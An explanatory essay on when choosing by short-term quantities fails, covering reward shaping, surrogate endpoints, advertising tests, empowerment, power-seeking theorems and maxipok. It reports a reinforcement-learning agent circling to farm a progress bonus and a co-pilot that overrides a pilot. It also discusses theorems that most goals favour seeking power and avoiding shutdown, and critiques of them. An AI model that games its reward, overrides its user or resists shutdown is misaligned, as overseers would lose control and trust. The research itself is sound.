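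Mussmann also constructs problems in which the greedy agent's error is (1 + h)/5 times the smallest possible. In one, the greedy agent measures four unknown quantities separately and rather imprecisely, which leaves a fifth of the initial error. Four precise measurements of different mixtures of the same quantities would leave only 1/(1 + h) of it. With h = 100, the greedy agent's error is about 20 times the smallest possible. The agent never measures a mixture because, at each step, measuring the most uncertain quantity reduces the error slightly more.

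### A start-up that can lose almost the whole prize

Some problems have no useful bound on the loss. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (Wang, 2026) models a firm whose value fluctuates randomly. If the value reaches a milestone, investors pay a reward, and if it falls to a lower limit, the firm fails and gets nothing. At each moment, the entrepreneur chooses an activity, which determines the running cost, how fast the firm's value tends to rise, and how much it fluctuates. The myopic policy always uses the activity with the most expected growth per unit of cost.

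In Wang's main example, the firm fails at 0 and receives 10 if it reaches 10. It has three activities:

| Activity | Expected growth per unit of cost | Growth relative to fluctuations (2 × growth rate / variance) | Where the best policy uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and risky | 20 | 0.2 | Above 4.31 |
| Intermediate | 16.7 | 1 | From 2.23 to 4.31 |
| Expensive and safe | 13.3 | 4 | Below 2.23 |

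The myopic policy uses the cheap, risky activity everywhere. It falls furthest short of the best policy when the firm is about 8% of the way from failure to the milestone. From there, the myopic policy has a 16% chance of success and is worth 1.6 after costs. The best policy costs only about 0.5 more to run, but it has a 95% chance of success and is worth 9.0 after costs, a difference of 7.4 on a prize of 10. Even halfway to the milestone, the myopic policy is worth 7.2 and the best policy 9.7.

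Wang proves that the myopic policy can lose arbitrarily close to 100% of the prize compared with the best policy. This happens, for instance, if the cheap activity fluctuates wildly, the safe one hardly fluctuates, and both cost very little compared with the prize. A firm close to failure would then almost certainly reach the milestone under the best policy and almost certainly fail under the myopic one.

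The general bound doesn't help here, because δ can be nearly as large as the prize and the model has no discounting. Wang proves that the myopic policy can lose almost the whole prize even when the entrepreneur can choose when to abandon the firm.

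## Replacing the immediate quantity with a better one

An agent that would lose too much by maximising immediate reward can still compare its options one step at a time, rather than planning many steps ahead at every choice, if it changes the quantity it compares. The shop in the inventory example did this by counting each leftover unit as a saving of 9. An agent with a model of its problem can calculate a suitable quantity. An agent without a model needs something it can measure soon that predicts the long-run result.

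### Adding the value of the next state

An agent always chooses well if it maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted optimal continuation value, by Bellman's equation. In the farmer's field at γ = 0.9, a good field is worth 60 and a poor one 54 under the best policy. Tending a good field scores 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60, while cropping it scores 10 + 0.9 × 54 = 58.6. The farmer therefore tends it.

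The agent doesn't need exact continuation values to choose optimally, as long as its estimates rank the best option first. Lee (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, studies value iteration, a standard way of calculating continuation values. The agent starts with a guess of each state's value, and in every round replaces it with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted guess for the next state. Lee proves that acting on these values becomes optimal after a finite number of rounds, even if the values are still far from correct.

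In the field example, a farmer who starts by guessing a value of 0 for both conditions gets values of 10 and 2 after one round. The gap of 8 already makes tending the better choice in both conditions, and tending remains better in every later round. After ten rounds the values are still only about 41 and 35.

### The shaping formula

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, study a slightly different correction. They give each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward *r* for moving from *s* to *s′* with

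r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Researchers call this reward shaping. If the farmer sets Φ to the true values, 60 for a good field and 54 for a poor one, the scores at γ = 0.9 are:

| Condition now | Action | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Tend | 6 + 54 − 60 | 0 |
| Good | Crop | 10 + 48.6 − 60 | −1.4 |
| Poor | Tend | 0 + 54 − 54 | 0 |
| Poor | Crop | 2 + 48.6 − 54 | −3.4 |

A farmer who maximises this score chooses to tend every time, which is the best policy. Each negative score shows how much the farmer would lose by cropping once and then returning to the best policy.

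An agent that plans for the long run can use any potential at all (if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded) without changing which policy is best. Over a whole future, the added terms come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts.

How well an agent chooses when it looks only one step ahead depends almost entirely on Φ. Suppose the farmer sets Φ at 0 for a good field and 10 for a poor one. Cropping then scores 19 in a good field, where tending scores 6, and 1 in a poor field, where tending scores −10, so the one-step farmer always crops. A farmer who adds up the same scores over the whole future still finds tending best, by 60 to 28 when starting from a good field.

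The one-step farmer's potential can be quite inaccurate and still lead to the best policy. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to tend both good and poor fields, and the farmer does so if a good field's potential exceeds a poor one's by more than about 4.4. The true difference is 6, but even 100 would do no harm. At γ = 0.6, the best policy is to crop good fields and tend poor ones, so the difference must lie between 3.3 and 6.7. If it is set any higher, the farmer tends good fields that would be better cropped.

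### Rewarding progress

Designers often add a bonus for progress instead of a difference in potentials. In Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the shaping paper, a cyclist loses 1 point for every move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. With an added bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forwards scores 2 and a move back scores −1, so the cyclist gains 1 point by going forwards and back. Without discounting, repeating this forever is worth more than reaching the goal.

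Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal prevents the circling, because a step back then loses an extra 3 and each round trip loses 2 overall. Ng and colleagues prove that differences in potential are the only additions that are safe in general, since any other bonus can make a worse policy look best in some problem.

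A cyclist who looks only one move ahead would still ride straight to the goal under the faulty bonus, because moving forwards scores 2 and moving back scores −1 at every point. So a correction can work for a one-step agent but fail for a planner. The reverse is also possible, since a bad potential is harmless to a planner but can badly mislead a one-step agent. Anyone who corrects a reward therefore has to know which kind of agent will use it.

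Klassen also describes how Ng and colleagues built potentials without solving the problem first. In one example, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner and receives a reward of −1 for each step. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so the agent gets roughly 0.8 squares closer per step. From eight squares away it needs about ten steps, which suggests a potential of −10. A one-step agent with this potential heads for the corner. It would still do so if every potential were halved, because every move has the same reward.

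In a harder version, the agent must collect four flags in order before it goes to the corner. One potential for this task depends only on how many flags the agent has. If the whole trip takes about 50 steps, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. This helps a long-run learner by rewarding it at every flag, but it doesn't guide a one-step agent until the agent is next to a flag, because until then all its moves score the same.

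*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that giving certain learning algorithms a shaped reward is equivalent to starting their value estimates at the potential Φ. The potential is then an initial guess that the learner corrects with experience, whereas a one-step agent with a fixed potential never corrects it.

### Values that assume bad choices later

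If the optimal continuation values are too hard to find, an agent can instead calculate the values of its current policy and choose the action that scores highest on them. This uses the one-step deviation test to improve a policy. The new policy is never worse than the old one, but it can be far from optimal.

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, October 2026) shows this in a problem with a single decision. We can picture the agent as a worker who can resign with nothing, resign with a payment of 10, or work another month for 9 and face the same choice again. With γ = 0.9, working for ever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

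Suppose the worker's current policy is to resign with nothing. The payment then scores 10. Working scores 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, because under that policy the worker resigns with nothing next month. The worker therefore takes the payment, even though working every month would be worth 90.

Repeating the calculation corrects the mistake. Under the new policy, facing the choice is worth 10, so working another month scores 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, which is more than the payment. But a worker who acts after the first calculation has already left. Oren and colleagues prove that a single calculation finds the best change to one state's choice if the agent can never return to that state. The first calculation fails in the example because a worker who stays faces the same choice next month, and it leaves out the gain from choosing better then too.

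### How often the values of random play are enough

An agent without a sensible current policy could value each option as if it would choose at random ever afterwards. At γ = 0.9, a farmer who picks each season's action by tossing a coin gets 48.5 from a good field and 41.5 from a poor one. The gap of 7 makes tending the better choice in both conditions, so a farmer who relies on these values follows the best policy. At γ = 0.6 the gap is still 7, which is slightly too large, so the farmer tends good fields as well as poor ones and gets 15 instead of 15.6 from a good field.

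Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how often this shortcut finds the best policy. They used 155 benchmark problems: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. Each problem is deterministic after the start and lasts between 10 and 200 steps. They used a program to list every state and action, which let them calculate the values of random play exactly. They also ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for five million steps on each problem.

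| | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Best option on random-play values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| It is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

The shortcut was therefore exact in 104 of the 155 problems, or about two thirds, and in 80 of the 95 that PPO solved.

Scoring a move by the average result of random play afterwards fails when one later mistake would ruin a good start. Suppose an agent can take 1 and stop, or enter a maze where it must choose correctly at ten two-way turns to win a prize of 100. A random player gets through once in 1,024 attempts on average, so entering scores about 0.1 and the agent takes the 1. An agent that tried every route through the first four turns before assuming random play would find the route with only six turns left to guess. That route scores 100/64, or about 1.6, so the agent would enter the maze.

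Even where the values of random play rank the options correctly, an agent that has to estimate them by trial may not be able to tell the options apart. If the only alternative to the maze's prize is nothing, the correct first turn has the higher value, but the agent may need hundreds of random attempts to see any difference. Laidlaw and colleagues combine the two difficulties in one number, the effective horizon:

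H = k + log_A(m)

Here *k* is the number of steps the agent must search exhaustively, *m* is the number of random trials it needs for each sequence of *k* actions, and *A* is the number of actions available at each step. The number of steps the agent needs in order to learn grows exponentially with H instead of with the full length of the problem. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO solved this problem in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst case for a problem of that length is about 10²⁵ steps.

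In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance to the same problems by making the agent repeat its previous action 25% of the time. In more than half of the problems, choosing the action with the highest expected return if all later actions were random still got the agent at least 95% of the way from the worst possible return to the best. The agent reached that level in many more problems when it first searched up to four further steps ahead.

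None of this supports choosing by immediate reward, because the values of random play include rewards all the way to the end of the game. The proportions also depend on which problems are tested. Game designers usually want a beginner to score something by pressing buttons, so the values of random play may be a better guide to good moves in games than to good decisions in business or medicine.

### Measuring a stand-in

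A doctor can't calculate a treatment's continuation value from a table of states. Doctors, companies and governments usually choose by a surrogate, a short-term measurement used in place of a long-run result. A trial might measure blood pressure after three months instead of counting strokes, which take years to appear.

The statistician Ross Prentice published the standard condition for a good stand-in in 1989. The treatment must affect the long-run result only through the stand-in. In symbols, if T is the treatment, S the stand-in and Y the long-run result, then

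P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

and S must also help to predict Y. For example, if a pill and a low-salt diet both bring patients' blood pressure down to 130, the two groups should go on to have the same risk of stroke. If the patients on the pill have more strokes, blood pressure has left something out. The condition resembles the definition of a state, because S must capture every difference between the treatments that matters later.

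A stand-in can meet this condition and still be the wrong thing to maximise. Suppose treatment affects survival only through a test score, and patients survive if they score 5 or more and die otherwise. Without treatment, three patients all score 5 and survive. With treatment, two score 7 and one scores 4, so the average score rises from 5 to 6 but one patient dies.

### The surrogate index

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the short-term measurements into a prediction of the long-run result. Their surrogate index is the expected long-run result given all the short-term measurements, E[Y | S₁, S₂, …], estimated from older records that contain both the measurements and the result. In the example with three patients, the index would be 1 for a score of 5 or 7 and 0 for a score of 4, so its average would fall from 1 to 2/3.

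The index also makes it possible to weigh several measurements against one another. Suppose older records show that having a job a year after a training course goes with an extra 100,000 in earnings over the next decade, and that having a certificate goes with an extra 50,000. A new course raises the share of people with a certificate from 20% to 60%, but lowers the share with a job from 50% to 40% because people spend longer studying. The course looks harmful if judged by jobs alone. On the index, it gains 20,000 per person through certificates and loses 10,000 through jobs, for a net gain of 10,000 per person.

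For the effect on the index to equal the effect on the long-run result, three things must be true:

1. The comparison between people who get the treatment and people who don't is fair, for instance because the experimenters assigned them at random.
2. The treatment affects the long-run result only through the stand-ins in the index. This is Prentice's condition, applied to the whole set.
3. The stand-ins predict the long-run result in the new setting as they did in the older records.

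The training course could easily violate the third condition. If certificates used to go only to skilled people and the new course gives one to everybody who attends, a certificate no longer predicts an extra 50,000. The course could also violate the second condition by giving people contacts who find them better jobs five years later. The index would then understate the course's value.

Adding more stand-ins makes the second condition more plausible, because the treatment has fewer ways to affect the long-run outcome without changing at least one of them. Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. Employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years. This is encouraging, but early and later employment are the same kind of quantity, unlike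 heart rhythm and death.

### Heart drugs that worked on the stand-in

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a stand-in that is associated with better long-run results, yet makes the long-run result worse. Suppose 500 of 1,000 heart patients have irregular beats, and 4% of those 500 die within a year, compared with 2% of the others, for a total of 30 deaths. If the irregular beats caused the difference, giving all 1,000 patients a drug that stopped irregular beats and did nothing else would reduce the deaths to 20. If the drug also causes a fatal reaction in 3% of the people who take it, about 50 die, even though the drug has stopped every irregular beat.

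Something like this happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves the patient with extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that can kill. It was therefore plausible that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

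The investigators first gave patients one of three drugs and checked heart recordings to see whether it suppressed their irregular beats. It did in about three quarters of them, and only those patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the stand-in, irregular beats, in every patient in the main trial. The investigators stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final totals, after an average of ten months, were 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

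| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

On the drugs, 8.3% of patients died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The drugs must have endangered patients in some way that didn't show up in a count of extra beats, which violates Prentice's condition. A doctor treating patients one at a time would have had little chance of noticing, because more than nine in ten survived the ten months and some heart patients die on any treatment.

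An earlier and much smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had the same pattern. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with recordings at week six had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective drug against arrhythmia and noted that they hadn't designed the study to test survival. The recordings also left out patients who had died, a gap that affects many stand-ins. A drug that killed the patients with the worst arrhythmias would therefore improve the average recording.

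CAST shows that suppressing extra beats was a bad target for these drugs in these patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since applied the result too widely. The trial included only patients who had had heart attacks and faced an unusually high risk, so it provided no direct evidence about people with other heart conditions. Evidence that a stand-in fails, like evidence that it works, may not apply to a new group.

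### More advertisements, less revenue later

A website that shows more advertisements usually earns more that day. But people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call "ads blindness". Suppose one more advertisement per page raises revenue by 10% at once, but users gradually become 15% less likely to click. Revenue ends up at 1.10 × 0.85, or 93.5% of what it was. In a week-long test, the company would still gain 10% by adding another advertisement and lose 9% by removing one. A company that follows these short tests therefore keeps adding advertisements while its revenue falls.

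Running the test for longer doesn't settle the matter easily. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect of a change drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and that even a small drift can hide what users have learned. At Google they used two comparisons that remove the immediate effect:

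- After some months in which two groups of users see different advertisements, both groups see the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking comes from what the users experienced earlier.
- While the test is running, a fresh group drawn at random each day sees the new advertisements alongside the group that has had them all along. Both see the same thing that day, but only one group is used to it.

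The second comparison showed how users' willingness to click changed over time. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, it moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) built a model that uses measurements from a short test to predict the long-term change in users' willingness to click on advertisements. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, they report that the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages they led to, determined whether users became more or less willing to click. Google used the model's predictions to judge other changes, so its engineers could still choose by a short-term score that included an estimate of the later effect. In 2011 the company changed how its advertising auctions ranked ads, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. Over two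 years, it also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

The paper gives no revenue figures, so an outsider can't tell how much the short tests would have cost Google. It acknowledges that the model was based on very few observations, because each took a study of about three months, and that changes to the design of the page were much harder to predict than changes to the advertisements. An engineer who used the model to choose a new page layout would be relying on an untested relationship.

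The size of the later effect also varies between companies. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) found that the long-term effect of advertisements was much smaller than the short-term one. On LinkedIn's news feed, a short test may therefore lead to nearly the same decision as a long one.

For 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023) varied the number of advertisements per hour for more than seven million listeners on the music service Pandora. The effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months, but the effect on how much people listened took more than a year to settle. If Pandora had fitted an index to three-month or even six-month results, it would have mistaken a partial change in listening for the full one.

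## Power, survival and unknown distant effects

Nobody can calculate continuation values for a choice whose effects may last for centuries. A government deciding whether to allow a new technology can't list the possible states the way a farmer can list the conditions of a field. It also has no final result to wait for, whereas Pandora could wait a year to see how much people listened.

Some people still defend choosing actions by a single near-term quantity in such cases. They might maximise power, because it is useful for almost any later purpose, or the probability that humanity avoids disaster, because so much else depends on it. Others count only the effects they can foresee, because they think the rest fade away or cancel out.

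### Counting what an agent can bring about

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a quantity called empowerment as a local and universal utility function. It is local because an agent can calculate it from its own actions and sensors over the next few steps. It is universal because the calculation doesn't mention any goal. In symbols, the empowerment of a state is

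max over p(A) of I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's next *n* actions, S′ is what its sensors read afterwards, and I is the amount of information, in bits, that the actions carry about the reading. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions at random. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

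Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can stay put or move one tile in any of four directions, and can sense which tile it is on. It can reach 13 tiles in two steps from the middle of the floor, which gives an empowerment of 3.7 bits, but only six from a corner, which gives 2.6 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore leaves the corner, whatever its owner later asks it to fetch.

Empowerment measures only results that the agent controls. Eight buttons that each light a different lamp give 3 bits, but if every button lights a lamp at random, they give none. It also doesn't measure what the results are worth. A button that calls an ambulance gives only 1 bit, since a person can either press it or not, but an injured person needs that button more than the eight lamps.

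### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, propose a measure that does take account of value. They imagine giving every state a random reward, which amounts to drawing a goal at random. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent that starts there could do on average across all such goals, if it followed the best policy for each. In symbols,

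power = (1 − γ)/γ × (average best value − average reward)

Subtracting the average reward removes what the agent gets from its present state, which it can't change. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent must move in one step to a state where it will stay forever. If it can reach only one state, its power is 1/2. With two it is 2/3, with three it is 3/4, and each further state adds less. Delay reduces power. An agent that must wait one step before choosing among three states has more power than one that can choose between two immediately only if the discount factor γ is above 2/3.

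Turner and colleagues describe a kind of problem in which maximising this average is exactly right. An agent receives random tasks from a known distribution and has as much free time as it needs between them. In its free time, it should go to the state with the highest average best value. An ambulance crew does something similar when it waits near the places that most calls come from. Once a call arrives, the crew has a particular goal and should drive to the patient, even if that leaves it badly placed for other calls.

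The same framework explains why many goals favour keeping options open. In one example, a very far-sighted agent can end up in any of eleven permanent states. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so ten elevenths of goals favour avoiding any particular one, such as being switched off.

But Turner and colleagues point out that the most powerful state is not always the best choice for most goals. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to want any of three towns. The red line serves two of them directly. The blue line serves the third and connects to the red line further on, so its passengers can reach all three. A very patient passenger has a power of 3/4 on the blue line and 2/3 on the red line. Yet two passengers in three would reach their town sooner on the red line.

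### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney looks for a version of the claim that needs almost no assumptions about goals. Each position an agent could be in gives it a choice of lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with their probabilities. If position A offers every lottery that position B does, and some others, no agent does worse in A. If an agent in A can also shift the probabilities in any of B's lotteries slightly in every direction, then every agent that cares at all which outcome occurs does better in A and would take a small risk to get there.

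Staying alive typically has this advantage over dying, because a living agent could always choose to do nothing. Free information never leaves an agent with fewer lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking of options by power can predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to prefer.

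The proof uses a choice like this one. A hospital authority assigns a new doctor at random to one of four hospitals. The doctor may either veto one hospital, which gives the others a probability of 1/3 each, or favour one, which gives it a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The table shows the doctor's expected utility.

| What the doctor wants | Veto one | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one hospital (worth 0, the rest 1) | 1 | 0.83 |
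| To get one hospital (worth 1, the rest 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Average if each hospital's value is random, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A doctor who is easy to please should use the veto, and one who is hard to please should favour a hospital. Averaging over random goals, as Turner and colleagues do, always produces an answer. Here it produces an exact tie, even though the choice matters to both doctors.

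Tarsney adds that power is a better guide when an agent could gain nearly all of it. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be in the best possible position, whatever its goals. But for one agent among many rivals, seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

### Objections to counting goals

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) asks whether results of this kind support the prediction that advanced AI systems would take power from humanity. One of his objections is that being useful for many goals doesn't make something worth any sacrifice. Stolen money would help a bank robber achieve many goals, but most people also care about fairness and other people's welfare, so they don't rob banks. Agents with several goals have to weigh a gain in power against what they would give up for it, which a rule of maximising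 power leaves out.

Thorstad also doubts that we can infer much about likely goals from a claim about most possible goals. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we randomly shuffled the moral values of these four acts, most of the resulting rankings would put some other act above helping, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to mug her. Similarly, designers choose the goals they train AI systems to pursue, so anyone who treats the systems' goals as random needs to argue that the designers will have little success.

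The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. In a later version of Turner's theorem, most goals favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, but that reply relies on what the agent values rather than on the number of states.

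Tarsney's result about positions that offer strictly more avoids the problem with Dreamland because it compares lotteries directly instead of counting states. But it rarely applies to real choices.

Even where power is a good estimate of continuation value, an agent that maximises power alone ignores immediate reward, so it never gives up power to obtain that reward. Yuqing Du and colleagues encountered this problem in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), where a computer co-pilot helped a pilot to land a simulated lunar craft. When they gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the co-pilot tended to override the pilot and keep the craft hovering, because a landed craft can reach fewer places.

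### Maximising the chance of an acceptable future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. An existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A permanent world tyranny could therefore count, even if everyone survived. The rule is appealing because the future could be so large that a small reduction in the chance of losing it would outweigh any benefit today.

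Suppose that acceptable futures are worth 1 and have a probability of 0.80, while catastrophes are worth 0. The expected value is 0.80. Raising the probability of an acceptable future by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the expected value. Making acceptable futures 5% better raises the expected value to 0.80 × 1.05 = 0.84, a gain of 0.04. Someone who can do only one of these and follows maxipok chooses the first, which gains a quarter as much as the second.

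William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the futures that avoid it, an action that changes P to P′ and K to K′ gains

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the other futures better. Someone who follows maxipok maximises only the first term.

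In one example, governments can form a strong world government to prevent terrorists from using biological weapons to kill everyone. This would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the whole future 5% worse. Maxipok favours forming the world government, even though doing so lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

### Are acceptable futures nearly equal in value?

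Maxipok would be safe if acceptable futures were all worth about the same, or if nobody could influence the differences between them. MacAskill and Assadi discuss several reasons to think that futures are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal.

One argument is that any civilisation that survives and is good enough might gradually improve until it is close to the best possible. A reply is that an immortal dictator could hold power for ever without caring about what is good, or deliberately avoid arguments that might change their mind.

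Value might also have an upper limit that most acceptable futures come close to. A hundred billion people living free and happy lives might be nearly as good as any future could be. But badness doesn't seem to have such a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times worse. Futures could then differ greatly in how much suffering they contain, and reducing that suffering might be worth more than anything else.

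The best use of resources might also be more than a thousand times better than almost any other. A future would then be nearly worthless unless people used its resources that way. But different groups may control different shares of the resources. If the group that uses them best controls 30%, the future has about 30% of the greatest possible value. Raising that share to 33% makes the future about 10% better, even if it prevents no catastrophe.

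It may still be true that no change short of extinction lasts. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would not justify maxipok either, because tyrannies would also fade and only extinction would be worth preventing. They think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. For example, AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can make exact copies of themselves and check them against backups. Nobody has seen this happen, so the estimate is largely a matter of judgement. The second term also requires that people alive now can predict which actions would make the permanent arrangements better.

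### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Several commenters defended maxipok in reply to *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarising the paper. One pointed out that Bostrom had called it at best "a rule of thumb". A few counterexamples can't refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other simple rules. The commenter also objected that showing better actions exist doesn't tell people how to find them.

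The comparison can reverse if successful projects of one kind are easier to find. Suppose a project to add 0.01 to the probability of an acceptable future has a 50% chance of success, while a project to make acceptable futures 5% better has only a 10% chance. Their expected gains are 0.005 and 0.004, so the first is now better. Another commenter gave a reason to expect such a difference. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

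Another reply was that most permanent changes for the worse might destroy more than 90% of the future's value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so someone who follows maxipok would already try to prevent them. This would make maxipok right more often, but it doesn't cover the world government that makes the future 5% worse.

These replies turn maxipok into a claim about what people can achieve. Anyone who relies on it needs evidence that trying to improve acceptable futures usually gains less than trying to make them more likely. The importance of survival doesn't establish this, as with the other targets that matter a great deal but aren't all that matters.

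### Effects that fade or cancel out

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore observed that nobody can show that one action is better than another without assuming that its distant effects won't reverse the balance of good in its nearer ones. He thought this assumption plausible because later events depend more and more on circumstances that would be the same whatever the agent did. J. J. C. Smart compared the effects of an action to ripples on a pond, which soon die away.

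Even if the effects don't fade, they might be as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out in expectation. In either case, all the options have the same expected value beyond some date, so an agent can compare them using only their effects before that date.

James Lenman challenged both ideas in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Actions affect who is born, and those people have descendants, so the effects can grow instead of fading. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Hitler. Even a driver who holds up traffic for a minute may change when a couple conceive, and therefore which child they have.

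Lenman also doubted that ignorance entitles us to treat good and bad distant effects as equally likely. Even if it does, he argued, the foreseeable effects are such a small part of the total that they give us only a very weak reason to act.

An agent can still rank actions by expected utility when their unknown distant effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose one action saves a life and another doesn't, and each is equally likely to lead to a million extra deaths or a million fewer in the distant future. The first action is better by one life in expectation. The agent can't be confident that it will turn out better, but the distant effects give no reason to prefer the other action.

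This answer requires the agent's evidence to be symmetrical. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes this simple case from a complex one, in which there are reasons to expect distant effects of a particular kind but no clear way to weigh them. Mosquito nets, for instance, save children's lives, which may change population size, the economy and politics for better or worse. We have some evidence about these effects, so we can't assume they cancel out.

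Suppose a programme has a near benefit worth 10. One plausible theory predicts distant benefits worth 300, and another predicts distant harm worth 200. The programme is worthwhile if the first theory has a probability above 0.38. Someone who can't say whether the probability is closer to 0.3 or 0.5 can't tell whether to go ahead. Doubling the near benefit lowers the threshold only to 0.36. A small trial might settle a question about next year, but it won't reveal effects that take centuries to appear.

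### How much weight an uncertain forecast deserves

If an agent can partly foresee distant effects, it should give its forecasts some weight. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, calculate how much in a model of a perfectly patient agent, one that values a benefit equally whenever it arrives. The model makes these assumptions:

- Before making a forecast, the agent knows that events of this kind have an average value of μ, with a variance of σᵤ².
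- Its forecast equals the true value plus a random error that is zero on average.
- The variance of the error is σₑ² × t, so it grows in proportion to how far away the event is.
- The true values and the errors follow normal distributions.

The agent's best estimate is then

μ + D(t) × (forecast − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σₑ²/σᵤ²

D(t) is the share of the variation in forecasts that comes from real differences in value. The less reliable the forecast, the closer the agent's estimate should stay to the average, μ.

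Suppose μ is 0 and α is 0.1 per year. If an event is worth 100, the agent's estimate of its value averages 50 when the event is ten years away and 10 when it is 90 years away. To an observer who knows the true value, the agent seems to discount the future. Gabaix and Laibson call this "as-if discounting".

The weight falls much more slowly than under ordinary discounting. After 90 years it is still 0.1, whereas an annual discount factor of γ = 0.9 would reduce it to less than 0.0001. If the agent forecasts a benefit of 100 in 90 years, it should prefer that to a certain benefit of 5 today, while an agent that ignored every distant forecast would take the 5.

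As-if discounting shrinks as forecasts improve and disappears if the agent knows the true values, so it doesn't show that later benefits matter less. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. The monkeys may have understood the foraging task better.

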